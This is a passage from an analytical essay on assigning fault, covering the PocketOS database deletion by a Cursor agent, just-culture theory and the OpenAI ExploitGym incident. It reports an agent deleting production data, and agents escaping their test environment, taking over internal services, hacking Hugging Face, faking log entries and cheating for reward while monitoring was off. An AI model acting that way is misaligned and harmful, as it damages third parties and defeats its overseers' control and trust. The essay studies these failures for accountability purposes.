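PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental counters that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data, though it later did.

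Public accounts tended to stop at the agent. An entry title in the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* listing describes the database as "Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent", and the Tom's Hardware headline *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also attributes the deletion to the agent. Crane traced the causes further back, calling the incident a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a failure of backup architecture, but he did not include PocketOS. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* also faulted PocketOS, citing the exposed token and the lack of a recent backup elsewhere.

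**The agent's "confession".** When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had broken every rule it had. Crane treated this as the agent "on the record". The Daily WTF objected that a language model asked to explain itself produces plausible text from the rules and prompts in front of it, not a report of what made it act. That seems right, and an investigator should rely on the log of commands instead. The rules are still worth checking. The agent quoted one that banned "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program for tracking changes to code, and the agent had deleted the volume through Railway's interface, so the rule didn't clearly cover the deletion.

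Cursor distinguishes between hard limits on an agent and instructions that only steer the model, and tells customers in *LLM safety and controls* that they can't rely on language models to always make safe decisions. Sensitive actions need a person's approval by default, according to Cursor's *Agent Security*. But customers can turn on a mode called Auto-Run, in which the agent runs destructive commands without asking, according to a reply about a different deletion in *Critical incident*, a thread on Cursor's forum. Crane doesn't mention which setting PocketOS used. The Daily WTF assumed that the team had switched protections off, but offered no evidence. Whether the missing approval was PocketOS's choice or a failure of Cursor's main safeguard depends on whether the team had done so.

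Crane wrote that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, disputes this. In it, Abdelwahab said that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS's token had the widest access possible, though he conceded that Railway's design hadn't made the choice obvious. The Daily WTF's writer tried creating a token and found that even the narrowest kind could do anything within one environment. A token for managing the live site's domains could therefore still have deleted the live site's data. A narrower token would have helped only if it hadn't covered the live environment, so choosing the wrong type may not have been a but-for cause of the deletion.

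Railway gave anyone who deleted a volume through its dashboard 48 hours to undo it, but deleted the volume immediately when a program sent the same command. Crane wanted Railway to require confirmation, which the Daily WTF's writer thought unusual for commands sent by programs. A delay avoids that dispute because it doesn't interrupt anyone. Abdelwahab reported that Railway had since added the 48-hour delay for programs too. He also said that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made backups look unavailable. Some of the weekend's damage may therefore have happened because Railway was slow to find out which backups it still had.

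HFACS fits this case badly. An analyst could class the deletion as a decision error and the exposed token as a precondition, but the upper levels would then describe only PocketOS, and Railway and Cursor would be outside the picture. CAST can include all of them as controllers. The table adds the criteria that a causal score leaves out:

| Party | What it could have changed | Likely effect | Foreseeability and cost |
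|---|---|---|---|
| Model (developer: Anthropic) | Train it to stop and ask before any irreversible step | Would have prevented the loss if it worked that day | The risk was well known, but no training method guarantees this |
| Tool maker (Cursor) | Require approval for destructive commands in every mode | Probably would have prevented the loss | Users had reported earlier deletions; more approvals would slow customers down |
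| Customer (PocketOS) | Keep the token out of the agent's reach; keep recent backups elsewhere | The first might have prevented the loss; the second would have cut it to hours | The token's power was hard to see, but the need for separate backups was not; both steps are cheap |
| Cloud provider (Railway) | Delay deletions by programs as well as people | Would have prevented nearly all the loss | Railway already offered the delay elsewhere and extended it within days |

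The agent's command and the missing delay were both but-for causes, and the lack of an approval step probably was too. Each of these scores 1, and the Shapley shares would depend on how many of PocketOS's lapses the analyst chose to list.

Judged by control, foreseeability and cost, the evidence is strongest against Railway for the missing delay and against PocketOS for the missing backups. Railway had already recognised the danger of deletions made by a person. PocketOS could have read in Railway's documentation, which Crane himself quotes, that wiping a volume deletes its backups. He called that warning "buried", which is a fair complaint about Railway, but a company whose customers can't operate without its data has good reason to look for it.

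Cursor's responsibility depends on whether PocketOS had used the Auto-Run setting to turn off the approval step for commands. Crane cited a December 2025 case in which an agent kept running commands after its user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug. If the approval step was on and the agent got past it, Cursor had been warned about that kind of failure four months earlier. If PocketOS had turned it off, the same published history counts against PocketOS.

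## When does a mistake become misconduct, and who should decide?

Control, foreseeability and cost can show that someone should have acted differently, but not whether that person deserves retraining, dismissal or prosecution. Airlines and hospitals have worked on this problem for decades. They depend on staff to report their own mistakes, and people who expect punishment tend not to report them.

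A common answer is a "just culture", which the British psychologist James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, described as an atmosphere of trust in which people share safety information but also know which behaviour is unacceptable. Reason opposed punishing every error, but he also opposed a general amnesty, because front-line staff usually know who the habitual rule-breakers are and lose confidence in a system that lets them carry on.

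Organisations with a just culture commonly distinguish four kinds of behaviour:

- **Honest error:** a nurse reaches for one drug and picks up another.
- **At-risk behaviour:** a nurse skips an identity check on a busy ward because skipping it has come to seem harmless.
- **Recklessness:** a nurse knows that skipping the check puts this patient in serious danger, and skips it anyway for no good reason.
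- **Wilful violation:** a nurse knowingly breaks a rule, whether or not doing so seems dangerous.

Recklessness is misconduct and honest error isn't. It is harder to classify at-risk behaviour and rule-breaking by someone who sees no danger in it.

The amount of harm a mistake causes is a poor guide to whether it was misconduct. David Marx (2001), in *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”*, compared scenarios from hospital blood services. In one, a new employee takes blood from a patient who is annoyed by the bright lights. The rules require her to label the tubes at the bedside, but she turns the lights off and labels them at the nurses' station, where she mistakes a stray tube for one of hers. The patient later has a moderately severe reaction to the wrong blood. In another, a technologist forges a colleague's initials to avoid asking a supervisor she dislikes for a second check. She issues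 the right blood and nobody is hurt. Marx considers the forger more culpable, since the employee who mislabelled the tube saw no serious risk in what she was doing.

People often disagree about these labels. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026) showed short films of medical incidents to 449 people in Spain, most of them health workers, and asked them to classify each act as honest error, at-risk or reckless. Only 48.4% of the answers matched the researchers' own classification, compared with about a third expected from random guessing. For acts the researchers considered reckless, 67.4% matched. The researchers deliberately chose borderline cases, so ordinary cases should be easier. But none of the films ended in a death, and a death would probably have made the judgments harsher.

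### Reason's questions

Reason proposed a series of questions for judging each unsafe act in an accident separately:

1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, it is sabotage or something similar, and probably a matter for the police.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or an unauthorised drug? Taking the drug for an illness is less blameworthy than taking it for pleasure.
3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? If the procedure was available, workable, clear and correct, this may be recklessness. If it wasn't, the fault lies more with the organisation.
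4. Would a comparable person have done the same? If so, the error is probably blameless.
5. If not, had the organisation trained or selected the person badly, or given the job to someone too inexperienced? If it had, the person is still largely blameless. If it hadn't, this may be negligence.

Someone with a history of blameless errors may need more training or a different job, but Reason didn't treat that history as evidence of guilt.

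The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines replacing the person with someone in the same line of work, with similar qualifications and experience, who knows only what the person knew at the time. Reason also suggested asking real colleagues whether they could be sure they wouldn't have made the same mistake. This makes the test a partial defence against hindsight bias.

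In the payment case from the first section, the clerk would probably pass the substitution test. The manager who switched off the second check might not reach that test. If the firm's rules clearly forbade switching it off and staff could have worked with it on, Reason's third question already points to recklessness.

Failing the substitution test doesn't establish that a worker was at fault. A technician's faulty wiring contributed to the 1988 train crash at Clapham Junction in London. A properly trained colleague would have done the work differently, but this technician was largely self-taught and had little supervision. James Reason therefore put most of the blame on the railway.

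Reason estimated, from experience rather than a count, that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless. The figure covers acts by individual workers, so it is weak evidence about decisions by senior managers, who have more time to think and more control over working conditions.

### When a whole organisation accepts the risk

The substitution test works badly when everyone in the comparison group has the same bad habit. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, where rubber seals had failed in the cold. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but the shuttles had returned safely, and NASA and its contractor had come to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

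In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described the normalisation of deviance. An organisation accepts a small departure from what it expected, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the standard for judging the next one. Vaughan argued that NASA's managers reached their fatal decision step by step, by following the agency's procedures for accepting risks, and that they hadn't broken its rules or knowingly risked the crew's lives.

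A colleague from the next office would probably have made the same decision as any one of those managers, so an investigator who compared each manager with a peer could clear all of them. That might be fair to each individual, but it would not show whether the standard they shared was reasonable.

One remedy is to choose the substitute from outside. American courts did something similar in the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, in which tugboats without working radios missed a weather forecast and lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs carried such radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. By the same reasoning, Boeing couldn't settle the question of fault by showing that it had used the same assumptions about pilots for all its models.

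Dissent inside the organisation is also useful evidence, because it can show that comparable people with the same information reached a different conclusion. On the night before the Challenger launch, the contractor's engineers argued against flying in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them. At Knight Capital, other groups had automatic shutdowns that the router lacked.

The investigator should also apply the substitution test to whoever allowed the habit to develop. In the training slides *Just Culture's shifting "line in the sand"*, Cromie, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, describes George, a junior aircraft technician who ruins a $200,000 part by using an unapproved tool. The company stocks only one of the correct tools, and George would have had to wait an hour for it. Senior colleagues often use the unapproved one, and his manager has just told him to finish the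 job. George would pass the test, but his manager might not if managers elsewhere would have bought a second tool.

Cromie found that maintenance staff at one aviation company reasoned much as just culture recommends but differed among themselves on how much discipline was appropriate. Managers were less punitive than operational staff, and long-serving employees were less punitive than newer ones. A panel of colleagues may therefore be harsher than management.

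### What turns a mistake into misconduct?

Ignored warnings, concealment, false statements and personal gain are usually the most important kinds of evidence. Each can help show what someone knew or intended, but can also mislead.

A warning matters only if it reached the person and made the danger reasonably clear. At Knight, the earlier trading loss meets that test far better than the unread emails. To call the managers' response to that loss reckless, an investigator would also need to show that the managers had recognised the wider danger and decided to accept it.

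Concealment is often more revealing, since people who hide a fact usually know that it matters. In the Robodebt case, Mark Withnell knew that the plan depended on averaging when he told colleagues that it didn't. But while someone who hides a danger before the harm knew about the danger, someone who hides an error afterwards may only be afraid of losing their job. Marx suggests that the employee who mislabelled the tube might have lied about following the rules if she had expected punishment. That lie would have been misconduct, but it wouldn't have made the original mistake deliberate.

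British prosecutors drew a similarly unsupported conclusion when they charged sub-postmasters who had signed false accounts only to keep their branches open. An investigator has to establish what a false statement was meant to hide.

Personal gain is strong evidence of misconduct when it is direct, as with Navinder Sarao, who profited from price movements caused by his own fake orders. It is weaker evidence against employees, because almost all of them benefit a little when their company does well. A finding of misconduct doesn't require personal gain. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found Withnell's conduct corrupt even though it attributed that conduct partly to pressure at work.

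### Who draws the line?

Sidney Dekker argues in *Just culture* (2008) that advice on where to draw the line between mistake and misconduct neglects the more important question of who draws it. In his view, an act is culpable only because people describe it in a certain way, so whoever has the power to choose the description largely decides the outcome.

His main example is a British heart surgeon in New Zealand who faced manslaughter charges after three patients died. The deaths could also be described as a failure to check the skills of doctors arriving from abroad, or as a staffing problem, since the surgeon testified that he had to operate with only medical students to assist him. Treating the deaths as manslaughter leads to punishment, while the other descriptions lead to skills tests and more staff.

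Dekker makes the same point about Reason's questions, since the person who decides whether a procedure was workable may be the manager who wrote it. Staff often have to adapt written rules to get their work done, so calling each departure a "violation" assumes that the rule was right and the worker wrong. *The differences between human error, at-risk behavior, and reckless behavior*, from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, supports part of this criticism. It finds that hospital leaders can often define the categories correctly while their disciplinary procedures work quite differently.

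Dekker goes too far in suggesting that culpability is only a matter of description. Whether Withnell knew about averaging when he denied it is a fact, no matter who runs the inquiry. How severely to judge the lie is more open to dispute. Clear criteria can also limit the power that worries Dekker, because a manager who must answer Reason's questions in writing has less freedom to punish an employee out of dislike or to protect a friend. An article in SKYbrary similarly argues that just culture depends on an organisation's ability to draw a clear line.

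The two sides are closer than they first appear. Reason thought that a wholly just culture was almost certainly unattainable, and Dekker accepts that people can and must make these judgments. He also reviews several candidates for the job, none of them ideal:

- Some countries have a judge who reviews a prosecutor's case before it can go ahead and can take the industry's interests into account. That judge may still know little about the work.
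- Others place a specialist prosecutor inside the regulator. The prosecutor will understand the industry, but the regulator may have contributed to the accident, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.
- Professional boards know the work best, but may sacrifice a member to protect the profession's reputation.

At a minimum, the person who decides shouldn't be someone whose own decisions are under investigation. That rules out George's manager, and it would rule out a company's executives when the company investigates its own accident.

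### Separate tracks

Governments have dealt with part of this problem by having one body look for causes and another judge conduct. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) explains how this works under Annex 13. Safety investigators collect sensitive records, including cockpit voice recordings and witness statements. A country may allow these records to be used for another purpose, such as a trial, only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to the current investigation and future ones.

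The protection mainly covers what people say. It doesn't cover the flight-data recorder's measurements after an accident, and the final report is public. But ICAO opposes using a report's analysis and conclusions to decide blame in court, partly because investigators sometimes have to rely on hypotheses.

The United States has a firmer rule for civil suits for damages. Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the US Code, as published by govinfo, bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in these suits. eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* applies this ban to the board's own report, which gives the probable cause, but allows courts to admit its investigators' factual reports. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a judge excluded both the board's report and parts of an expert's statement based on it. The ban doesn't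 cover criminal trials, and prosecutors can still read a published report for leads.

Inquiries that can force people to testify need a different protection. Witnesses before an Australian royal commission generally can't refuse to answer on the grounds that the answer might incriminate them. In return, prosecutors generally can't use those answers against them. Withnell's admissions to the National Anti-Corruption Commission had similar protection.

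These bodies also require different amounts of proof. A civil claim must be more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is a much higher standard. The same evidence can therefore support both a finding of civil liability and a criminal acquittal.

Australian inquiries usually apply the civil standard but take a stricter approach to grave allegations, following *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, a 1938 divorce case about alleged adultery. Justice Owen Dixon wrote that "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences" shouldn't be enough for a finding that serious. An inquiry might accept an unsigned note as proof that a meeting took place, but require much stronger evidence that a minister lied at it.

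### How much does the mandate explain?

The table compares the official inquiries into the four historical cases. Several cases had more than one inquiry.

| Case and body | Purpose | Powers | Standard of proof | Individuals named? | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash: CFTC and SEC staff | Explain the crash | Access to trading records | No formal standard | No | None |
| Flash crash: CFTC and prosecutors | Establish Sarao's breaches of law | Court proceedings, extradition | Civil and criminal; settlement and guilty plea | Yes | Payments, jail and home detention |
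| Knight Capital: SEC | Enforce the market access rule | Can compel records and testimony | Civil; settled | No | $12 million, censure, outside consultant |
| 737 MAX: Indonesian investigators | Prevent a recurrence | Access to wreckage, recorders and records | No formal standard | No | None |
| 737 MAX: House committee | Oversee the FAA and inform new laws | Can compel evidence | No formal standard | Yes | None |
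| 737 MAX: federal prosecutors | Prove fraud by Boeing and Mark Forkner | Criminal charges | Criminal; only Forkner went to trial | Yes | Boeing paid; Forkner acquitted |
| Robodebt: Royal Commission | Establish how the scheme arose and who was responsible | Can compel evidence | Civil, stricter for grave findings | Yes | None; referred people to other bodies |
| Robodebt: National Anti-Corruption Commission | Decide whether six people were corrupt | Can compel evidence | Civil, stricter for grave findings | Yes | None; could refer people to prosecutors |

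Each body's mandate explains much of what appears in the last two columns. The SEC named nobody at Knight, and its rule didn't require it to find a guilty individual. Indonesia's investigators left blame to others because Annex 13 required them to. If a royal commission had examined Knight, it would very likely have asked who left the router without a limit and why.

When two verdicts differ, it is useful to check whether both could be true. The two official accounts of the flash crash could both be true, as could the House committee's criticism of Boeing and Forkner's acquittal, and the findings that Kathryn Campbell breached the public service code but wasn't corrupt. In all of these cases, the mandate and the standard of proof can explain most of the difference.

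Different mandates can't explain the dispute over the Ethiopian crash. The Ethiopian and French investigators both worked under Annex 13 with the same purpose, yet they gave incompatible explanations for the sensor's failure, so at least one of them is wrong. Different mandates also don't explain why the two Australian commissions disagreed about what Serena Wilson would have told Scott Morrison if he had asked about averaging.

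Other disputes come from how investigators weigh causes. In 1979 an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight hit Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, killing all 257 people on board. According to SKYbrary, the chief inspector of air accidents attributed the crash to pilot error, while a royal commission under Justice Peter Mahon blamed the airline. The pilots had flown below the minimum safe altitude, and the airline had changed the route in the flight computer without telling them. Removing either cause would probably have prevented the crash, so the investigators mostly disagreed about which mattered more.

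Mahon also accused airline staff of an organised attempt to deceive him. The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, ruled in 1983 that he had made that finding without proper evidence or giving the staff a fair chance to answer. His explanation of the crash and his accusation of dishonesty came from the same inquiry, but the accusation needed stronger proof and a fairer procedure.

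### Candour and accountability

The argument for keeping safety and criminal investigations separate is that fear of prosecution can make people withhold information. After a 1995 airliner crash in New Zealand killed four people, prosecutors obtained the cockpit voice recording for a manslaughter case against the pilots. According to Dekker, other pilots soon began disabling their recorders. In 1999, while the NTSB was investigating a pipeline explosion that had killed three people in Bellingham, Washington, federal prosecutors opened their own investigation. Several employees then refused to answer questions in either investigation. Dekker also writes that incident reports fell by 50% after air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a near miss.

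Protecting people who report their mistakes seems to increase reporting. British Airways promised that it would rarely discipline staff over reported incidents, and Reason records that reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995. NASA runs a reporting system for US pilots, who can avoid a penalty for an accidental breach if they report it within ten days. The protection excludes crimes, accidents and pilots with a violation in the previous five years. Reports to NASA rose from about 400 a month at first to more than 2,000 in the mid-1990s.

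None of these figures comes from a controlled experiment, and more reports don't necessarily mean fewer accidents. Reason describes a Swedish study in which a new reporting scheme produced more suggestions from workers but no significant fall in accidents. After workers received training in what to report, injuries became 56% less severe, but accidents were just as frequent.

Rules that protect people who report mistakes can harm victims. Dekker acknowledges that these rules can keep information from patients and their families. A safety report may explain a death in detail without saying whether anyone should be held accountable, and the body responsible for deciding that may never do so. No court tried Boeing as a company for the 737 MAX deaths. Protected testimony helped to establish that two Robodebt officials had acted corruptly, but nobody went to trial.

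Secrecy can also protect governments. In March 2026 ICAO approved changes to Annex 13 after some countries had ended safety investigations early or handed them to other bodies, so final reports were delayed or never appeared. Under new guidance, a country with a conflict of interest can delegate its investigation or invite observers. The guidance also stresses communication with victims' families. The changes apply from November 2028.

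Separating safety investigations from misconduct inquiries doesn't have to leave victims with nothing, because safety investigators can protect what witnesses told them while other bodies collect the emails, logs and contracts themselves. Robodebt's victims used the Royal Commission's evidence to seek more compensation. They also heard the Commission criticise ministers by name, something a safety investigation could not have offered them.

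## Who or what was at fault when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, but OpenAI was running the test without the protections it uses for customers, and its staff had seen warning signs three times since late May. The evidence suggests that both the model and the way people ran it were at fault, though commentators disagree about how much attention the model deserves.

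### The sequence of events

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to obtain a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it turned off the filters that normally block such requests. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

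Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, 2026.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | During training, left messages for one another on an internal software service and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around May 26 |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the service | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders found the message board and traced it to ExploitGym, but advised that the test didn't need to stop |
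| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and closed the known routes. OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7 |
| July 8–10 | Got back onto the internet, set up a new message board and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed | OpenAI didn't detect this |
| July 11–13 | Ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and copied private data and code | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out |
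| July 16–17 | Were still active inside OpenAI's research systems | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19–21 | Took control of part of OpenAI's research network | After a new alert, OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym, linked its agents to the intrusion on July 20 and said so publicly the next day |
| July 23–29 | | OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives, finding one last copy on July 29 |

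*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report. Two of its writers work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked from records that OpenAI supplied, and their remit did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or decisions. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

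*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) puts these numbers too early, in its entry for June 27. The board that METR and Redwood studied began on July 8, after OpenAI had wiped the earlier one, so the June responders can't have ignored its 70,000 messages.

In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The alert on July 19 was internal, but it concerned the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in a day later, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and Hugging Face confirmed that an intruder had stolen those credentials. This was a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. The campaign group Public Citizen, writing in Tech Policy Press, asked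 Congress to find out what had happened during that week.

The July statement also described the test environment as "highly isolated" and did not mention the earlier warnings. OpenAI called the findings preliminary. The people who wrote them may not have known about the warnings, although others at the company did.

### Evidence about the model

According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions said that an agent must use only the specified flaw and would fail if it used another approach, so the agents weren't following orders too literally.

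Many agents also wrote that the attack was out of bounds in their chain of thought, the reasoning these models write out before they act. A summary published with the technical report, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes one agent that held back because the attack would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued.

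Such text is better evidence than the "confession" in the PocketOS case because the agents produced it before acting and not in reply to a demand for an explanation. It may still be an incomplete account of what made them act, but it at least shows that they had information that this was off limits.

Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts they studied, all of them small and obvious trials. Wherever agents wrote about their reasons, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff. The faked entries are therefore weak evidence that the agents were hiding the attack from people, much as the sub-postmasters' false accounts were weak evidence of theft.

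The attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any exercise. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed. OpenAI's explanation in July, that the agents were after the test's solutions, was at best incomplete.

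OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training, in which models earn rewards for completing tasks. People designed those tasks and rewards, but nobody chose the behaviour they produced. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to copy it. The agent earned the reward by submitting the copy, which made similar cheating more likely. In a training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed systems they had no permission to explore. The rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

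Impossible exercises seem to have been the immediate trigger. Of the 898 exercises, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them work.

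That trigger was also partly a human decision. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some exercises might be impossible, and OpenAI could have used its own results to identify which ones to suspect. OpenAI still gave agents very large budgets to work on them, and the agents had little to gain by giving up.

Some agents refused to take part, including one that wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". But of 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined in. James Reason's substitution test is of little use here, because most of the agents were copies of the same model. A fairer test would put a different model in the same position. GPT-5.6 Sol offers a partial comparison, since some of its agents joined too. They made up only about 5% of the attackers, but that share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tens of thousands of agents in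 the tests ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Evidence about people

OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the filters, because the tests can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, since a monitor can read an agent's reasoning without affecting its score. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the chains of thought of most of its internal coding agents, but it didn't use them on these tests. Its only explanation was that it had historically concentrated this monitoring on coding.

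In its August technical report, OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the summary, also published in August, it wrote that they "should have", which goes beyond describing cause and comes close to admitting fault.

How serious each missed warning was depends on what people knew at the time. The team that noticed odd behaviour in May may have had little reason to expect an attack on another company, since the first message on the board had only asked for a missing file. The June responders' advice to let the hacking test run is harder to defend. They had found that agents in the test were using an internal service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, and stopping it would have caused little more than a delay.

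The restart in July looks even worse, because OpenAI's staff by then had evidence that agents had taken over an internal service with administrator powers. They fixed the service, and the tests resumed two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response didn't understand that agents had been using a message board, although other responders had found it eight days earlier.

Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, attributes this partly to scattered evidence. A researcher reading a transcript could see strange model behaviour, a security tool could detect suspicious use of credentials, and an engineer could see a broken service. Each view suggested a different and narrower repair. Singh warns that fixing a service can come to seem reason enough to restart, and compares this with Diane Vaughan's account of how NASA came to accept damaged seals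 before the Challenger launch.

Singh uses the term "delegated discretion" for an agent's freedom to choose how it pursues a task. He argues that a company that grants this freedom remains responsible for enforcing the limits on it, even if nobody could have predicted the method an agent would choose. OpenAI didn't need to foresee every step of the attack to stop a test whose agents had already broken its rules.

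Stopping the test in June might not have been enough, though. OpenAI paused its tests in early July, and the intrusion began four days after they resumed. A June pause would have prevented the intrusion only if someone had used the time to ask why the agents were behaving this way.

None of this establishes misconduct. OpenAI hasn't published who received each warning, who approved the restart, or whether anyone objected. Nguyen and colleagues find it telling that the company fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Before drawing a conclusion from the firings, an investigator would need to know what the researchers had warned about, when, and why OpenAI fired them.

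### Two but-for tests

After the incident, OpenAI ran two experiments that resemble but-for tests. Each changed something people had decided and estimated what would have happened instead.

In one, OpenAI gave models ExploitGym exercises with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products, and measured how readily they tried to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI reported that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold compared with the barer settings it used for research. That is strong evidence that the settings mattered, but there are two reasons for caution:

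- OpenAI didn't say which model it tested. It had stopped running the research model on July 25, so the result may come from a different one.
- A 100-fold drop still leaves some risk. Applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, it would leave about seven, and a single agent had found the credentials and shared them with the rest. Then again, most agents joined after others had made progress, so a group of seven might never have got that far.

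In the other experiment, OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That alert might not have prevented the breach. When a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, responders correctly traced the activity to the test, and the test continued. The lack of monitoring was therefore a but-for cause only if a July alert would have led someone to act differently.

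OpenAI now expects responders to pause activity that triggers the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. With that rule, monitoring probably would have prevented the intrusion. But OpenAI tested its current monitoring, which it expanded after the incident. Testing the version available in July would be a fairer way to judge whether leaving monitoring off was a fault.

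Both experiments changed the safeguards, but neither replaced the model with one that hadn't learned to cheat. So they can't show that the model mattered less than the safeguards, since both could have been but-for causes.

### "Rogue", "misaligned" or badly managed?

OpenAI attributes the break-in partly to its agents' behaviour and partly to its own failings. It lists four patterns of misalignment: cheating for reward, persisting at seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting one another's goals. It also says that it failed to extend its safeguards to internal tests and handled early warnings poorly. This explanation fits the evidence fairly well, though the detail is uneven. OpenAI published the minute at which an agent first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers, but not the name or rank of anyone who approved the restart.

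Nguyen and colleagues reject the words "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned". They describe the incident as a conventional failure of operational and technical safeguards, for which a company can be held accountable. They count 64 days between the first warning on May 26 and the shutdown of the last copy on July 29. The 46 days from that warning to the breach are a better measure of OpenAI's chance to prevent it, though still a long time. They are more concerned that inquiries that start with the model's behaviour will help OpenAI present the incident as new and unforeseeable.

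Critics of the term "rogue" are right. It suggests that the agents overcame a company that was doing its best to control them. That can't explain why OpenAI restarted the tests. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) similarly calls such language convenient for AI companies because it draws attention away from human responsibility.

OpenAI would also struggle to argue that an incident like this was unforeseeable. According to a LawAI commentary, METR had reported a few months earlier that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in Fortune (2026) that AI developers had long expected such an incident. In its technical report, OpenAI attributed the behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination may have been rare, but OpenAI's agents had been cheating, probing and leaving one another messages for weeks.

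The word "misaligned" is more useful. It describes a tendency to act against the developer's intentions, much as "defective" describes a brake that doesn't work, and a manufacturer can't escape blame by calling its brakes defective. Nguyen and colleagues object that a model's outputs are simply the result of human processes and decisions, but the same is true of a brake, and investigators still take brakes apart. Here, examining the model produced some of the strongest evidence about the company, because it showed that OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating.

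Poor management can't be the whole explanation either, because OpenAI could have run the same test with the same gaps in its safeguards and done no harm if the agents had given up on impossible exercises or stuck to the permitted method. Other developers have seen similar behaviour. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn told Scientific American that this suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training, since developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent it and still can't.

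Toner likewise wrote that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent such incidents. This makes OpenAI less blameworthy for failing to train the tendency away, but more blameworthy for running tens of thousands of these agents without monitoring, because developers who can't rely on a model's training have more reason to use other safeguards.

### Could OpenAI be liable?

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, compares agents to tools. *A view from DC*, by Zweifel-Keegan, reports his remark that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. The comparison fits poorly when an agent's instructions ruled out what it did. But his conclusion could still be right, because manufacturers can also be liable for tools that do things nobody asked for.

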